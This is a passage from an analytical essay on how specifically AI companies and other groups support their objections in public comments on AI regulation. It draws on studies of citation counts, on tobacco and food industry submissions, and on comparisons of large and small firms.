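Google's best-supported request was to protect inter partes review, through which a company can ask the Patent Office to cancel a patent that the office should not have granted. Google feared that the office would grant many patents on familiar functions performed "with AI", and that their owners would use them to block products and force companies to reveal technical secrets in court. It cited a study suggesting that the office's error rate for software may be nearly 40 per cent, and asked the office to stop rejecting sound requests for review on discretionary grounds, as in its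 2020 *Fintiv* decision. The study dates from 2013, so it can't show how often the office makes mistakes about recent AI patents, but an official could look it up and raise that objection.

On copyright, OpenAI warned that if Chinese developers had free access to data and American ones did not, "the race for AI is effectively over". Among other things, it asked the government to monitor litigation and weigh in where "fundamental, pro-innovation principles are at risk". It named no lawsuit, although the *New York Times* was suing it at the time. Meta asked for an executive order declaring that training on copyrighted data is fair use, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. Officials could draft such an order, but courts decide what copyright law permits. Companies can also leave a subject to a coalition such as AI Progress (2025), which filed its own comment on copyright.

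### When the White House asked for particulars

In September 2025 the White House science office asked which federal rules hinder AI. The trade association INCOMPAS (2025) replied to the request on 27 October, and OpenAI (2025) wrote to the office the same day. OpenAI did not mention the request, but much of its letter addresses the same question.

It named many more rules than it had in March, but explained some much better than others. For Order 2023, which governs how new power plants connect to the grid, it asked for standard extension periods and for automatic enforcement when participants miss deadlines. For Section 401 of the Clean Water Act, it asked only for shorter timelines, without giving the current duration or the one it wanted. It argued that Section 508, on accessible technology, is a poor fit for AI because AI systems are updated so often, but it did not identify a requirement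 that frequent updates make hard to meet.

OpenAI explained particularly clearly how US export law could delay safety testing and what agencies could do about it. The law can treat showing sensitive technology to a foreign colleague as an export, even inside the United States. OpenAI wrote that companies may therefore have to complete a lengthy licensing process before vetted staff can test whether a model would help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It asked two named agencies either to authorise such work in general or to confirm that it needs no licence. OpenAI did not report how many tests the process had delayed, or for how long.

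OpenAI also repeated its complaint about states, again using the phrase "bogging down innovation", but limited it to state rules on national security and praised states for trying out policies on child safety and education. It again named no state law in force, which is more excusable here because the White House had asked about federal rules.

By October, OpenAI was praising FedRAMP for a new, faster process. OpenAI's March complaint was specific enough that an official could compare the new approval times with the old ones, but nobody could make a similar check on the patchwork complaint.

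Large parts of the October letter resemble the invented comment C, which lists investments. OpenAI described six data centre sites in Texas, New Mexico, Ohio and Wisconsin and more than $400 billion of planned investment. Those passages would raise the letter's entity ratio even though they don't identify any rule.

INCOMPAS was one of the few commenters that tried to show the size of a harm. It said one of its members had waited more than four years to begin building a project on the West Coast because federal and state environmental reviews overlapped, but it named neither the member nor the project, so readers can't check the story. It also cited estimates that $240 to $280 billion of infrastructure spending enters federal permitting each year, that the process takes four to five years, and that it stalls $1.1 to $1.5 trillion. Multiplying the annual spending by the permitting time gives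 roughly $1.0 to $1.4 trillion, so the last estimate seems to be the total value of projects under review at any time, not the cost of delay. It also covers infrastructure in general.

Respondents don't need business experience to cite a specific law. In its *Comments to the Office of Science and Technology Policy*, the Reason Foundation, a think tank, cited the section of the US Code behind the rules for connecting data centres to the grid. It also acknowledged that a recent Supreme Court decision had already narrowed environmental reviews, which helps officials see what remains to be fixed.

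Asking for specifics probably helped, since OpenAI sent both letters to the same office under the same executive's name, only seven months apart. But OpenAI's building plans had grown in the meantime, which would have given it more experience with energy rules regardless of what the White House asked.

### What companies wanted from NIST

Companies also made requests about NIST's work in letters to other agencies. In October 2025, OpenAI asked for "crosswalks" showing how NIST's AI Risk Management Framework relates to existing laws, including the health privacy law HIPAA and a regulation on securities trading systems. It also wanted NIST to draft a "presumption of adequacy", under which regulators could treat companies that follow the framework as meeting the regulators' core requirements.

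The crosswalk is a clear task that NIST could start on. The presumption needs more support, because OpenAI didn't identify any HIPAA requirement that a company would satisfy by following the framework. The crosswalk is meant to identify those requirements, so asking for the presumption at the same time assumes its result. The presumption would also give legal weight to a framework that NIST wrote as voluntary guidance.

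Anthropic asked for security standards for the computing clusters that train and run AI, and for standards on confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a computer processes it. Google wanted voluntary tests for major AI risks and research on safeguards such as tamper-proofing. These requests are about as specific as a work programme needs to be. In them, neither company objects to a passage in the framework, perhaps because it is voluntary and imposes little that a company would need to resist.

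Letters to other agencies can't show how closely companies engaged with NIST's own questions. Microsoft answered NIST's 2021 request on the framework, and Dinesh cites its reply as evidence that companies often appeal to the OECD's AI principles. Citing principles shows which authorities a company respects, but a study of specificity would have to code what the company asked NIST to change. It would have to do the same for replies to NIST's 2026 request on AI agents.

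### Benefits and burdens

OpenAI's March letter is more specific about FedRAMP than about state laws, which suggests that companies are more exact about benefits they want than about burdens they oppose. The table shows whether this pattern holds in eight passages.

| Passage | Provision | System | How the harm arises | Size | Support | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Benefits wanted** | | | | | | |
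| OpenAI: faster security approval | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| OpenAI: environmental exclusions | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Google: patent review | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic: energy permits | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| **Burdens opposed** | | | | | | |
| OpenAI: state AI laws | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
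| Google: state AI laws | No | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Google: AI Diffusion Rule | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI: export licences for safety tests | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Three of the four benefits score "yes" on at least two elements, compared with one of the four burdens. That fits the idea but is very weak evidence for it. If four of the eight passages are specific and chance alone decides which, a split at least this uneven occurs in 34 of the 70 possible arrangements, or about half the time. Even a split of four to none would mean little, because these passages were picked for their contrasts and several come from the same letter. Requiring three "yes" marks instead of two would reduce the difference to two against one.

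The line between benefits and burdens is also unclear. A faster security review benefits a company that sells to the government, but it also relieves a burden, as do environmental exclusions and quicker energy permits. If all three count as burdens, three of the seven burdens are specific and only one benefit is left for comparison. Anthropic's detailed requests on chips fit neither category, because the company asked for restrictions that would fall mainly on chip sellers and foreign buyers.

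How familiar companies were with a rule may explain the pattern better. The most specific passages each concern one federal procedure that the company had probably dealt with, such as a security review or a patent challenge. The vaguest passages concern state legislation, most of which had not yet been enacted. A larger study could test this by recording whether each rule was in force, whether the company had to comply with it, and whether the company wanted a benefit or opposed a burden.

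### What larger collections add

*Where are the good policy ideas?*, by the AI company Imbue, analysed about 1,450 responses to NTIA's 2023 request for comment on AI accountability. It attributed 52 of them to corporations, 31 to industry groups, 76 to non-profits, 27 to academic groups and 1,262 to individuals. Its main complaint about the corporations, which matches the passages on state laws, was that many proposed remedies, such as audits and transparency reports, without identifying the harms these would prevent. It also found that corporations generally favoured regulating themselves, again without detail about the harm this would avoid, while many individuals described specific worries about their own lives.

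Twenty of the 52 corporations used the exact phrase "risk-based", and more made the same point in other words. The phrase alone doesn't identify which systems are risky or what their makers should have to do, so a company that wants strict rules for hiring software and one that wants almost no rules can both use it sincerely. Twenty-seven corporations mentioned NIST. Imbue found that every commenter who brought up NIST's framework or a similar standard did so with approval, which gives NIST little help in improving the framework.

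Imbue isn't neutral, because its finding that other companies' remedies don't match real harms supports its own position. It commented on the same request, and it prefers to make companies liable for the consequences of what they build. Of the 20 corporations that used the phrase "risk-based," only Imbue did so to oppose the approach. Imbue gives figures for particular words, but no count of the mismatched proposals and no rules for coding them. NTIA had asked about accountability measures such as audits, so companies that wrote mainly about remedies were partly answering the question. Imbue published its dataset, so someone else could code the 52 corporate comments properly.

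*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) analysed the Action Plan responses by counting how often terms appeared and by topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Individuals wrote mostly about how AI would affect people's lives, while other groups, including the private sector, were more concerned with developing AI. The topics in the final Plan were mainly the private sector's, such as security and development.

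These findings describe the subjects of the comments. A topic model would probably group a letter about "a patchwork of state laws" with one that cited two conflicting state deadlines, because both use the vocabulary of state regulation. Topic modeling could still save a lot of work in a study of specificity by finding every passage on state laws for coders, who could then check how many companies named a particular law.

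## The evidence companies cite

Evidence helps make a comment substantive because it gives a regulator a reason to believe the commenter. A company can cite a published study, as Google did on patents, or give figures without a source, as OpenAI did on security approvals. Citations are the easiest kind of evidence to count, and Tran and colleagues counted them in US comments on AI. A count of citations would include a published study but miss unsourced figures.

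### Counting citations in 2,664 comments

Tran and colleagues dropped short comments, leaving 2,664 from 40 dockets. Commenters cited their sources through hyperlinks, footnotes or reference lists. The researchers wrote separate instructions for each citation style and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model copy out every citation with the sentence it supported.

A source counted only if the commenter attached a link, a note number or a similar marker, so merely naming NIST's framework or the EU's data protection law did not count. The researchers also removed links to the request or executive order that a commenter was answering. But they instructed the model to return every instance of a repeated link, so one report linked five times seems to count as five citations.

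To check the model, four people marked up six comments. They agreed well on where the citations were (kappa 0.71) and perfectly on what type they were. The team then annotated another 101 documents and compared the model's output with their annotations. The model found about 90 per cent of the citing sentences, and about 82 per cent of the sentences it returned were correct. For links and footnotes, both figures were around 80 per cent. That is good enough for comparing large groups if the errors are similar in each, but Tran and colleagues don't report error rates by type of commenter. If the model identified academic reference lists more accurately than corporate hyperlinks, the difference in accuracy could create part of a gap between universities and companies.

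The researchers then sorted the sources into four kinds. They classified most of them with simple rules, such as looking for web addresses ending in ".gov". For 2,714 difficult cases, Claude Opus 5 searched the web and classified the source. The researchers kept the half or so of its answers that it was most confident about and dealt with the rest by hand. They checked 623 of the answers they kept, and 620 were right.

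The final count was 26,540 citations, made up of 14,403 to websites, 5,364 to research articles, 5,095 to government resources and 1,678 to legal sources. The website category includes news stories and blog posts, but also technical reports that AI companies publish on their own sites. The same report on a preprint server, where researchers post papers before peer review, would count as research, so companies' reliance on websites may look less scientific than it is.

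### Who cites what

Longer comments usually contain more citations, so Tran and colleagues compared the groups with a regression that adjusts for length. In simplified form, it is:

log(expected citations) = 1.389 + group effect + 1.261 × (log words − average log words) + organisation effect + docket effect

Civil society organisations cite 2.32 times as many sources as businesses in comments of the same length. This rate ratio comes from the model's group effect, which is zero for businesses and 0.842 for civil society organisations (e^0.842 = 2.32). The model also includes an organisation effect, to account for groups that cite heavily in everything they send, and a docket effect, to account for consultations that attract more citations than others.

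In this model, a business comment of typical length contains about four citations and a university comment nearly ten. Doubling a comment's length multiplies the expected number of citations by about 2.4, so a business would have to write twice as much as a university to cite the same number of sources.

| Commenter | All sources | Websites | Research | Government resources | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
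| Business | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| University | 2.40 | 1.52* | 8.16 | 1.59* | 1.19* |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 2.55 | 3.39 | 2.04 | 2.20 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 1.63* | 5.57 | 3.41 | 2.84* |
| Trade association | 1.67 | 1.73 | 1.13* | 2.29 | 3.33 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

*Rate ratios relative to business. An asterisk marks a ratio that is not significantly different from 1.*

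Only individuals cite less evidence than businesses. The four groups that cite more don't differ significantly from one another in their totals. The estimate for government bodies is especially uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.29 to 3.59.

Universities stand out for citing research and trade associations for citing law, but civil society organisations cite more sources of every kind. The model's coefficients imply that research articles make up about 11 per cent of a typical business's citations, 15 per cent of a civil society organisation's and 41 per cent of a university's. So businesses and civil society organisations cite a fairly similar mix of sources, and differ mostly in how many they cite.

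Trade associations cite legal sources more often than businesses do, but both groups cite few. The model estimates about 0.09 legal citations in a typical business comment and about 0.26 in a typical association comment. The paper's published coefficients give a ratio of 3.05, slightly below its published ratio of 3.33. The paper also lists 26 dockets for the model instead of 40 without explaining why, though the model covers all 2,664 comments. Neither discrepancy changes the overall pattern.

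Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with companies relying on informal sources and associations making the legal case. One reason to make a legal case is to warn an agency that it might lose in court. Libgober and Rashin (2023), in *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, distinguish comments that describe a policy's consequences from those that threaten the regulator with sanctions, especially by courts or Congress. But a threat to sue has little force when the agency is only requesting information. Another possible explanation is that associations employ more people who are used to writing in legal terms. A researcher could test the division of labour by checking whether companies cite less law when their own association has commented in the same docket.

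### Self-citation and preprints

Tran and colleagues found that about half of business comments cited the commenter's own work at least once. They counted a source as the commenter's own if it was on the commenter's website or had an author from the commenter's organisation. They had expected businesses to cite their own work more than other groups did, but no group differed reliably from another after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

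The differences between individual organisations were much larger. Thirty-eight commenters, 5 per cent of those in this analysis, made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations, or about 55 per cent. They were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. These are raw totals, so an organisation could reach the top 38 by commenting often and at length, without an unusually strong preference for its own work. The differences remain large in the regression, which adjusts for length and total citations. The middle 95 per cent of organisations cite themselves at between 0.17 and 5.85 times the rate of a typical organisation of their type.

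Tran and colleagues' figures show that universities cite their own research at a higher rate than businesses do. Of the research works universities cited, 40.3 per cent came from the same university, while the equivalent figure was 15.6 per cent for businesses and 1.6 per cent for trade associations. These figures don't support the statement in the paper's discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. The university figure is also hard to interpret, because it counts a law professor citing a computer scientist at the same university, even if the two have never met.

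Businesses do differ in the kind of their own research they cite. Preprints made up 75 of their 117 self-citations to research, or 64 per cent, against 38.5 per cent for universities. The researchers sensibly present this as a pattern for further study, since the numbers are small and a few AI companies could account for most of the citations.

Every group commonly cited preprints, which made up 41.9 per cent of all citations to research articles. After the usual adjustments, no group cited a significantly larger share than another. Of the 921 different preprints in the comments, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. AI research moves so quickly that a commenter who waited for peer review would often have to cite results about obsolete models. Citing a preprint is therefore not a sign of a weak comment, though an official has to check a preprint more carefully before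 relying on it.

### What a citation count misses

A citation mainly helps with one element of the six-element checklist, the support offered. If the source is a law, the citation may also identify the provision.

Counting citations misses evidence that has no published source, such as the report in the invented comment B that most incidents took nine days to trace. Tran and colleagues mention a survey in which 115 former EPA regulators said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations, both of which a company can supply without citing anything.

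Companies' own data could explain why they cite less, but the letters coded in earlier sections rarely contained such data. Those letters aren't a representative sample, though they suggest that many companies left out citations without offering better evidence instead. A researcher could settle the question by sampling business and civil society objections and recording whether each rests on a published source, the writer's own data, a worked example or nothing.

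Researchers may also have missed some company data. Tran and colleagues kept only the first file of each submission, so they did not count a company's own cost study if it was attached as a second file. Some submissions are also confidential. In two Scottish consultations on food promotions, about 70 per cent of industry responses were public, compared with at least 95 per cent of those from public bodies and charities, according to *Industry responses to unhealthy food retail promotion restrictions*. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the unpublished industry responses contained better evidence.

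#### Comments under two pages

Tran and colleagues justify dropping short comments by citing *Public Comments' Influence on Science Use in U.S. Rulemaking* (Desmarais, Hird and Costa, 2019), a study of comments on a major EPA emissions rule. Findings about a technical rule may not apply to an open question about AI, which a company can answer usefully in a paragraph.

The researchers don't know who wrote 2,125 of the short comments. If even a tenth came from businesses, including them would increase the number of business comments by about 30 per cent. Most of these would presumably cite nothing, so the average number of citations per comment would fall. The effect on the rate ratios is harder to predict, because the model adjusts for length and short comments from other groups would also be included. The finding that businesses cite less probably holds for organisations that write full letters,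 but it can't be extended to companies that typed a few sentences into a web form.

### Advocates and brokers

Tran and colleagues interpret their results using political scientist Roger Pielke's distinction between an "issue advocate", who presents evidence that narrows the choice towards a favoured policy, and an "honest broker", who widens the range of options. They call businesses' low citation rate "clear evidence" of issue advocacy, and describe civil society organisations as honest brokers because these organisations cite many sources of several types.

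Most companies that comment on a rule are probably advocates, but a citation count can't show that. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't record which policies a comment supported or how the writer used each source. A campaign group could cite forty sources in favour of a single ban while an engineer described three workable designs for a reporting system and cited nothing, and on the researchers' interpretation the campaign group would look like the broker.

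Counting citations does not show whether organisations use the same evidence to support opposing claims. *Use of supporting evidence by health and industry organisations* (Hardie, McCool and Freeman, 2022) examined how commenters in a New Zealand consultation on e-cigarettes used three popular sources on smoking and vaping among young people. Three industry organisations and four health organisations cited them to argue that few young people vaped or that vaping was reducing youth smoking. Fourteen health organisations cited the same sources to argue that youth vaping was high or youth smoking was rising.

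Tran and colleagues also argue that the companies' lack of citations conflicts with the AI industry's own calls for evidence-based policy. This criticism is fairer, because a company that wants the government to wait for evidence should be willing to supply some. It would be stronger if they had shown that the companies making those calls were the ones citing little. Businesses supplied fewer sources than most other groups, which counts against the simplest version of information capture, the theory that companies gain control of regulators by overwhelming them with technical material.

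### What tobacco and food companies did with their sources

Besides counting the sources that companies cite, public health researchers have checked who paid for those sources and whether they support the companies' claims. Nobody seems to have done the same for a large set of comments on AI.

#### Whether the source supports the claim

In 2012 the UK government consulted on standardised packaging for cigarettes. *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation* (Ulucanlar, Fooks and colleagues, 2014) compared parts of two tobacco companies' submissions with the studies they cited. It found 28 misleading uses of sources in 15 pages from British American Tobacco (BAT) and 13 in 26 pages from Japan Tobacco International. For example, BAT pointed out that none of the main reasons people gave in a survey for quitting smoking involved packaging, but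 the survey hadn't offered packaging as an answer.

These submissions would have scored highly on a count of citations, but one experienced researcher needed 26 working days to find the problems in 105 pages. An official with thousands of comments to read can't check them that closely, so a company that uses a misleading citation is fairly unlikely to be caught.

*Commercial use of evidence in public health policy* (Lauber, McGee and Gilmore, 2021) examined 26 submissions by food and drink industry associations to the World Health Organization and found 114 factual claims about regulation and its alternatives. The associations referred to evidence for 71 of the claims, and the researchers could identify the source for 56. Only six claims rested on peer-reviewed research that was independent of the industry, and all six misrepresented it to some degree. The International Council of Beverages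 Associations made all six.

One of the council's claims was about a tax on sugary drinks in Berkeley, California. The council wrote that people consumed six fewer calories a day from taxed drinks but 32 more from untaxed ones, a net increase of 26. Those numbers came from what people reported drinking. The council left out the same study's finding that sales of sugary drinks fell by 9.6 per cent and sales of water rose by 15.6 per cent. The claim would score well on several elements of the checklist because it names a policy, gives the size of the effect and cites a peer-reviewed study, yet it would give an official a badly distorted picture.

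Neither study checked how accurately health groups quoted their sources, so neither can show that industry was less accurate. Lauber and colleagues also state that they didn't compare how often industry and other commenters refer to their own evidence, though Tran and colleagues cite them as finding that industry does so more often. The finding that AI companies don't cite themselves unusually often therefore doesn't contradict the food study.

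#### Who produced the evidence

Two other studies compared opposing sides. *Evidentiary Support in Public Comments to the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products* (Hemmerich, Klein and Berman, 2017) analysed key comments on whether the US Food and Drug Administration should restrict e-cigarette flavours. Opponents of regulation were more likely than supporters to rely on sources that were not peer reviewed and had conflicts of interest. The study grouped comments by their position on regulation, not by whether they came from industry.

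In New Zealand, Hardie and colleagues compared 21 industry submissions with 36 from health organisations. Peer-reviewed work made up 37 per cent of the industry's sources and 64 per cent of the health organisations'. Sources with tobacco industry connections made up 15.5 per cent of the industry's sources and 4.3 per cent of the health organisations'. Of the 18 connected sources that industry cited, 11 were peer reviewed, so peer review didn't guarantee independence.

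The AI results are similar in that businesses cite far less research than universities do, but the research businesses cite is no more likely to be unreviewed. Tran and colleagues measured whether a commenter's own organisation had produced a source, but not who had funded it, so it is unknown whether the research is independent.

The self-citation measure can miss many sources with financial links to an industry, as research on tobacco companies shows. *‘It will harm business and increase illicit trade’* (Evans-Reeves, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2014) traced 74 sources that four tobacco companies used in the UK packaging consultation to argue that the policy would damage the economy and increase smuggling. It found financial links to the industry for 35 of them, only three of which the companies had disclosed. BAT quoted a retailers' group without mentioning that the group's money came from a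 trade body that BAT helped to fund. A search for BAT's name or web address among the authors would have missed this link. The measure would also miss an AI company's citation of a think tank or university laboratory it had paid.

But industry evidence can also be the most relevant. Of the 35 sources with industry links, 32 were about packaging, compared with 9 of the 38 independent ones. The linked sources were of poor quality, as none had been peer reviewed and 23 were only opinion. Officials may face the same choice with AI, because a company's tests of its own model might be the only direct evidence about it, while outside research might cover an older or smaller system.

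Lauber and colleagues suggest that consultations require respondents to declare who funded their evidence and to attach any source that isn't public. Agencies asking about AI could also ask companies how many cases their own measurements cover and how they collected the data. Comment B's figure of nine days would be much more useful if officials knew whether it came from four incidents or four hundred.

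## Whether large and small firms differ

The citation counts in the previous section treat business as one group, so they can't show whether start-ups support their objections better or worse than Google does. No published study seems to have measured whether large companies write more specific comments on AI rules than small ones. The nearest evidence comes from a study of what companies wanted from the AI Action Plan, and from research on US financial rules, which found that wealthier companies used more technical and legal language.

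### What counts as a large firm

A firm can be large by number of employees, revenue, assets, market value or lobbying spending, and these measures often rank firms differently. An AI laboratory with 200 employees may be worth more than a supermarket chain with 50,000. Apart from size, it also matters whether a company develops AI, because developers and users face different duties and know different things about the technology.

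Respondents on the European Commission's consultation portal report their company's size by choosing a band for its number of employees, and the top band starts at 250. Bertaglia and colleagues included this field in their dashboard of responses on the Digital Fairness Act, so anyone can already count how many small or large companies raised each topic. But the bands are crude. A manufacturer with 300 employees is in the same band as Microsoft, while the 200-person laboratory is in a lower one. A trade association presumably reports its own staff, so one that represents thousands of companies can appear small.

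US dockets generally record commenters' names but not their size, so researchers have to find it elsewhere. In *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024) did this for 264,709 comments on financial rules. They matched commenters' names to databases of banks, credit unions, listed companies and non-profits, and checked the matches for more than 30,000 comments by hand. This gave them financial or political spending data for 5,869 organisations, which had sent 52,672 of the comments. The same approach would work less well for AI because most start-ups would be missing from the data. Ordinary private companies in the United States have no share price and usually publish no accounts.

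Lobbying spending is easier to find but a weak measure of firm size. Libgober and Carpenter (2024), in *Lawyers as Lobbyists*, point out that exceptions in the disclosure law let many powerful advocates describe their work as lawyering instead of lobbying. Two equally large companies could therefore report very different sums for similar work.

### Worldviews in the AI Action Plan responses

Carvão and colleagues come closest to comparing large and small AI companies. They used a language model to sort the 10,068 Action Plan responses into Big Tech, Small Tech and Civil Society, and to label each response with two of six "worldviews":

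- Accelerationists want fast development and little regulation.
- Responsible AI advocates emphasise fairness, transparency and accountability.
- Open AI innovators want open models and shared data.
- Safety advocates focus on preventing catastrophic harm.
- Supporters of public interest AI emphasise rights and equal access.
- National security hawks treat AI as a strategic asset.

The researchers compared GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The two models agreed on the commenter's group about 99 per cent of the time and on worldviews about 85 per cent of the time. They chose Gemini for the full set because it was much cheaper, and added instructions for worldviews that overlap. They corrected some errors by hand, such as a Microsoft engineer's personal comment that the model had classed as Big Tech. They don't report how often Gemini's labels matched human ones, and both models could be wrong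 even where they agree.

They also read 45 responses closely. These came from 16 Big Tech companies, five Small Tech companies, four venture capital organisations, six industry associations, three large companies outside technology, and 11 universities, advocacy groups and similar bodies.

Big Tech was divided. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon mostly argued for speed and against regulatory barriers. IBM, Microsoft and Intel also wanted rapid investment, but put more weight on trust, documentation and voluntary standards. Anthropic was the main safety advocate. The companies also disagreed about openness. IBM and Meta argued that open models improve safety and American competitiveness, while Anthropic wanted export restrictions on some model weights.

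The five Small Tech companies varied at least as much. Workday and ServiceNow supported NIST's voluntary framework. Cloudflare wanted open-source models to move freely across borders, Snowflake wanted more shared data, and CrowdStrike focused on cyberattacks.

Venture capital firms were the most hostile to regulation. True Ventures called algorithmic impact assessments, in which a company examines the risks of its own system, a "gut punch to startups". Andreessen Horowitz wanted the government to punish harmful uses instead of regulating how developers build models. Like much of Big Tech, these investors wanted federal law to override state AI laws. Carvão and colleagues found that the large companies wanted certainty across a national market, while the investors wanted to protect startups that couldn't afford to comply.

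#### Why this doesn't settle the question

A company's worldview describes what it wants but doesn't show how precisely it asks for it. For example, "Cut red tape for AI" and "exempt companies with fewer than 50 employees from section 4(b)" could both count as "accelerationist", but an official could act only on the second.

The groups also don't separate large companies from small ones. All five Small Tech companies in the close reading are publicly traded and have thousands of employees, so the researchers' detailed findings about Small Tech include no start-up that submitted its own comment. Their list of 16 Big Tech companies leaves out Apple and Nvidia, and under their rules a comment from Nvidia would count as Small Tech. Civil Society includes trade associations and large companies outside technology. The model's instructions don't cover small companies outside technology, so it is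 unclear which group would include a dental practice or a ten-person recruitment agency.

Even with better groups, 16 comments are too few for a precise comparison. If eight of the 16 named a provision, the true rate for large technology companies could plausibly be from 25 to 75 per cent.

Some quotations suggest that companies outside Big Tech can be specific. True Ventures named two duties it feared, impact assessments and liability for harm that others cause with a developer's model, while Google named none in its complaint about state laws. Snowflake asked the government to identify at least 50 high-impact data sets for researchers. The National Venture Capital Association named two federal grant programmes for small businesses that it wanted to continue. But the researchers chose these quotations to illustrate worldviews, so we can't tell from them which group was more specific overall.

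A researcher could use the study's public data to study this question further. Gemini also gave each response narrower tags, including "Startup" and "Trade Group". The researcher could use these to find start-ups and put the associations in a separate group, then code the objections with the six-element checklist. The 485 discarded responses would also need checking, because the published totals don't show how many came from companies.

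### Wealth and technical language in financial rulemaking

Research on the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened US financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, has much better data on firm size. Carpenter and colleagues measured banks by assets and listed companies by market value, then counted the financial terms and legal citations in the comments these firms submitted.

Wealthier companies used more of both. Nearly every comment from a company worth over $50 billion contained more than 100 financial terms, while comments from less valuable companies tended to contain fewer. In one of the models for listed companies, each extra $1 billion of market value was associated with about 6.7 more terms.

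As explained earlier, such counts partly measure length, and they also include attachments. The bank comment with the most legal terms was a four-page letter with 112 pages of attachments, 105 of them the agency's own proposed rule. Carpenter and colleagues count such text deliberately, reasoning that engaging with the agency's wording shows sophistication. That makes sense if the commenter has marked changes on the rule, but an unmarked copy doesn't make an objection more specific.

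The study shows that wealthier financial companies send more technical and legal material. That material isn't necessarily more specific, but the finding makes it more likely that large companies would score well on naming a provision and proposing new wording, since both usually require someone to read the rule closely.

Commenters can also have that expertise without being wealthy. Occupy the SEC, a group that grew out of the Occupy Wall Street protests, sent regulators 325 pages on a rule restricting banks' own trading and investments. Among other things, the group pointed out that bankers could get round the limits by investing personally, and it asked regulators to close this loophole by treating an employee's or director's investment in a fund as the bank's own money.

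The findings may also not apply well to AI. Banks have dealt with detailed regulation for decades, and the comments in the study were mostly about proposed rules. Many AI companies are young, and US agencies have mostly asked them for general views. A large legal department is less useful when there is no proposed text to edit.

### Why either group might be more specific

Large companies have lawyers, policy staff and records from many customers. They can afford to estimate costs, and they may already comply with similar rules in another country. *Lobbying with Lawyers*, a study of banks' influence on financial rules, treats unequal access to legal expertise as a source of political inequality. On this view, small companies write vaguely because nobody on their staff has time to read a long proposal.

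A small company may know one burden in detail. The founder of a 12-person firm that sells CV-screening software, for example, might have written its technical documentation herself and know exactly how many days it took. A large company's letter has to cover many products and satisfy several departments, each of which may remove a detail it considers risky. Large companies can also give officials the details in private. *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking* (Libgober 2020) found that investors seemed to value financial firms' meetings with regulators more than their comments. If large AI companies also save their most useful details for meetings, their public letters will understate how specific they can be.

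Both expectations can be right if they apply to different elements of the checklist. Large companies might do better at naming the provision and the replacement they want, while small ones do better at identifying the system affected and explaining how the harm arises. The two groups could then have the same total score even though they gave officials quite different information.

A dispute over debit card fees shows how specific small firms' concerns can be. The Dodd-Frank Act limited the fees large banks could receive but exempted banks with less than $10 billion in assets. Carpenter and colleagues report that small banks still objected because they feared the limit would become the market norm. Small banks depended more on the fees than large banks did and had less room to cut costs. The Independent Community Bankers of America asked the Federal Reserve to require card networks to set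 two rates, one for exempt banks and one for the rest. This could have alerted an official who had thought only about the exemption to the problem. But the proposal came from an association, so it doesn't show that small banks would have written it themselves.

#### Small firms in EU consultations

The EU evidence shows that companies' language varies with their size, but it doesn't show whether specificity does too. In consultations on the Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act, Di Porto and co-authors found three groups of respondents with distinct language: individuals and micro organisations, small organisations, and medium to large ones. The groups differed significantly in how they used and understood terms such as "gatekeepers", "self-regulation" and "readability".

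Coders may misread comments when small and large firms use the same term differently. A small seller might use "gatekeeper" for the one platform it depends on, while a large company's lawyer uses the legal definition. A coder who knows only the legal meaning could miss that the seller has identified a particular system. A coder could also credit the seller with naming a legal category it didn't have in mind.

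Associations also speak for small firms. DIGITAL SME's *Here's how the European Union can make AI work for SMEs* summarises its response to the 2020 White Paper. The association named access to data and financing as the main barriers for small AI developers, and opposed "one-size-fits-all measures". The barriers are reasonably clear, but the objection could apply to any law. There were not yet any articles to seek an exemption from, so the vagueness may be due more to the consultation than to the size of the association's members.

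### How the mix of consultations can mislead

Large and small companies could appear to differ only because they respond to different types of consultation. In a hypothetical example, companies of any size cite a provision in 60 per cent of their comments when there is a draft text and in 10 per cent when there isn't. If large companies send 80 of their 100 comments on drafts and small companies send 20 of their 100, then 50 per cent of large companies' comments will cite a provision, compared with 20 per cent of small companies' comments.

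| | Large companies | Small companies |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on drafts | 80 | 20 |
| Of these, cite a provision | 48 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| Comments without a draft | 20 | 80 |
| Of these, cite a provision | 2 (10%) | 8 (10%) |
| Total that cite a provision | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

Within each setting, large and small companies cite provisions at the same rate, but the totals alone make large companies look two and a half times as likely to do so. Totals can even reverse the true order, an effect statisticians call Simpson's paradox. If small companies cited a provision in 70 per cent of comments on drafts and 15 per cent of the others, they would do so more often than large companies in both settings, but their overall rate would still be lower, at 26 per cent.

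The simplest solution is to compare large and small firms within the same consultation. If a researcher needs one overall figure, each consultation should have the same weight for both groups. Counting each consultation as half gives 35 per cent for both groups in the table.

Other differences between large and small companies can also distort the comparison. Large companies are more likely to be AI developers, and developers may write more precisely about model testing because they do it. If so, comparing OpenAI with a small retailer would mix the effect of size with the effect of building AI. Companies also comment on different subjects. A company that comments mainly on energy permits can cite established procedures, while one that comments on future state laws may have none to cite.

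Researchers shouldn't adjust for everything that differs, however. If large companies are more specific because they employ lawyers, then employing lawyers is part of the explanation, and comparing only companies with equally large legal departments would hide the effect the researcher wanted to measure. Adjusting for length could cause the same problem, because large companies may write more in order to include more detail. A study could report results with and without adjusting for length, since an official may care about both the number of usable objections and how many pages it takes to find them.

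### Who comments, and who leaves it to an association

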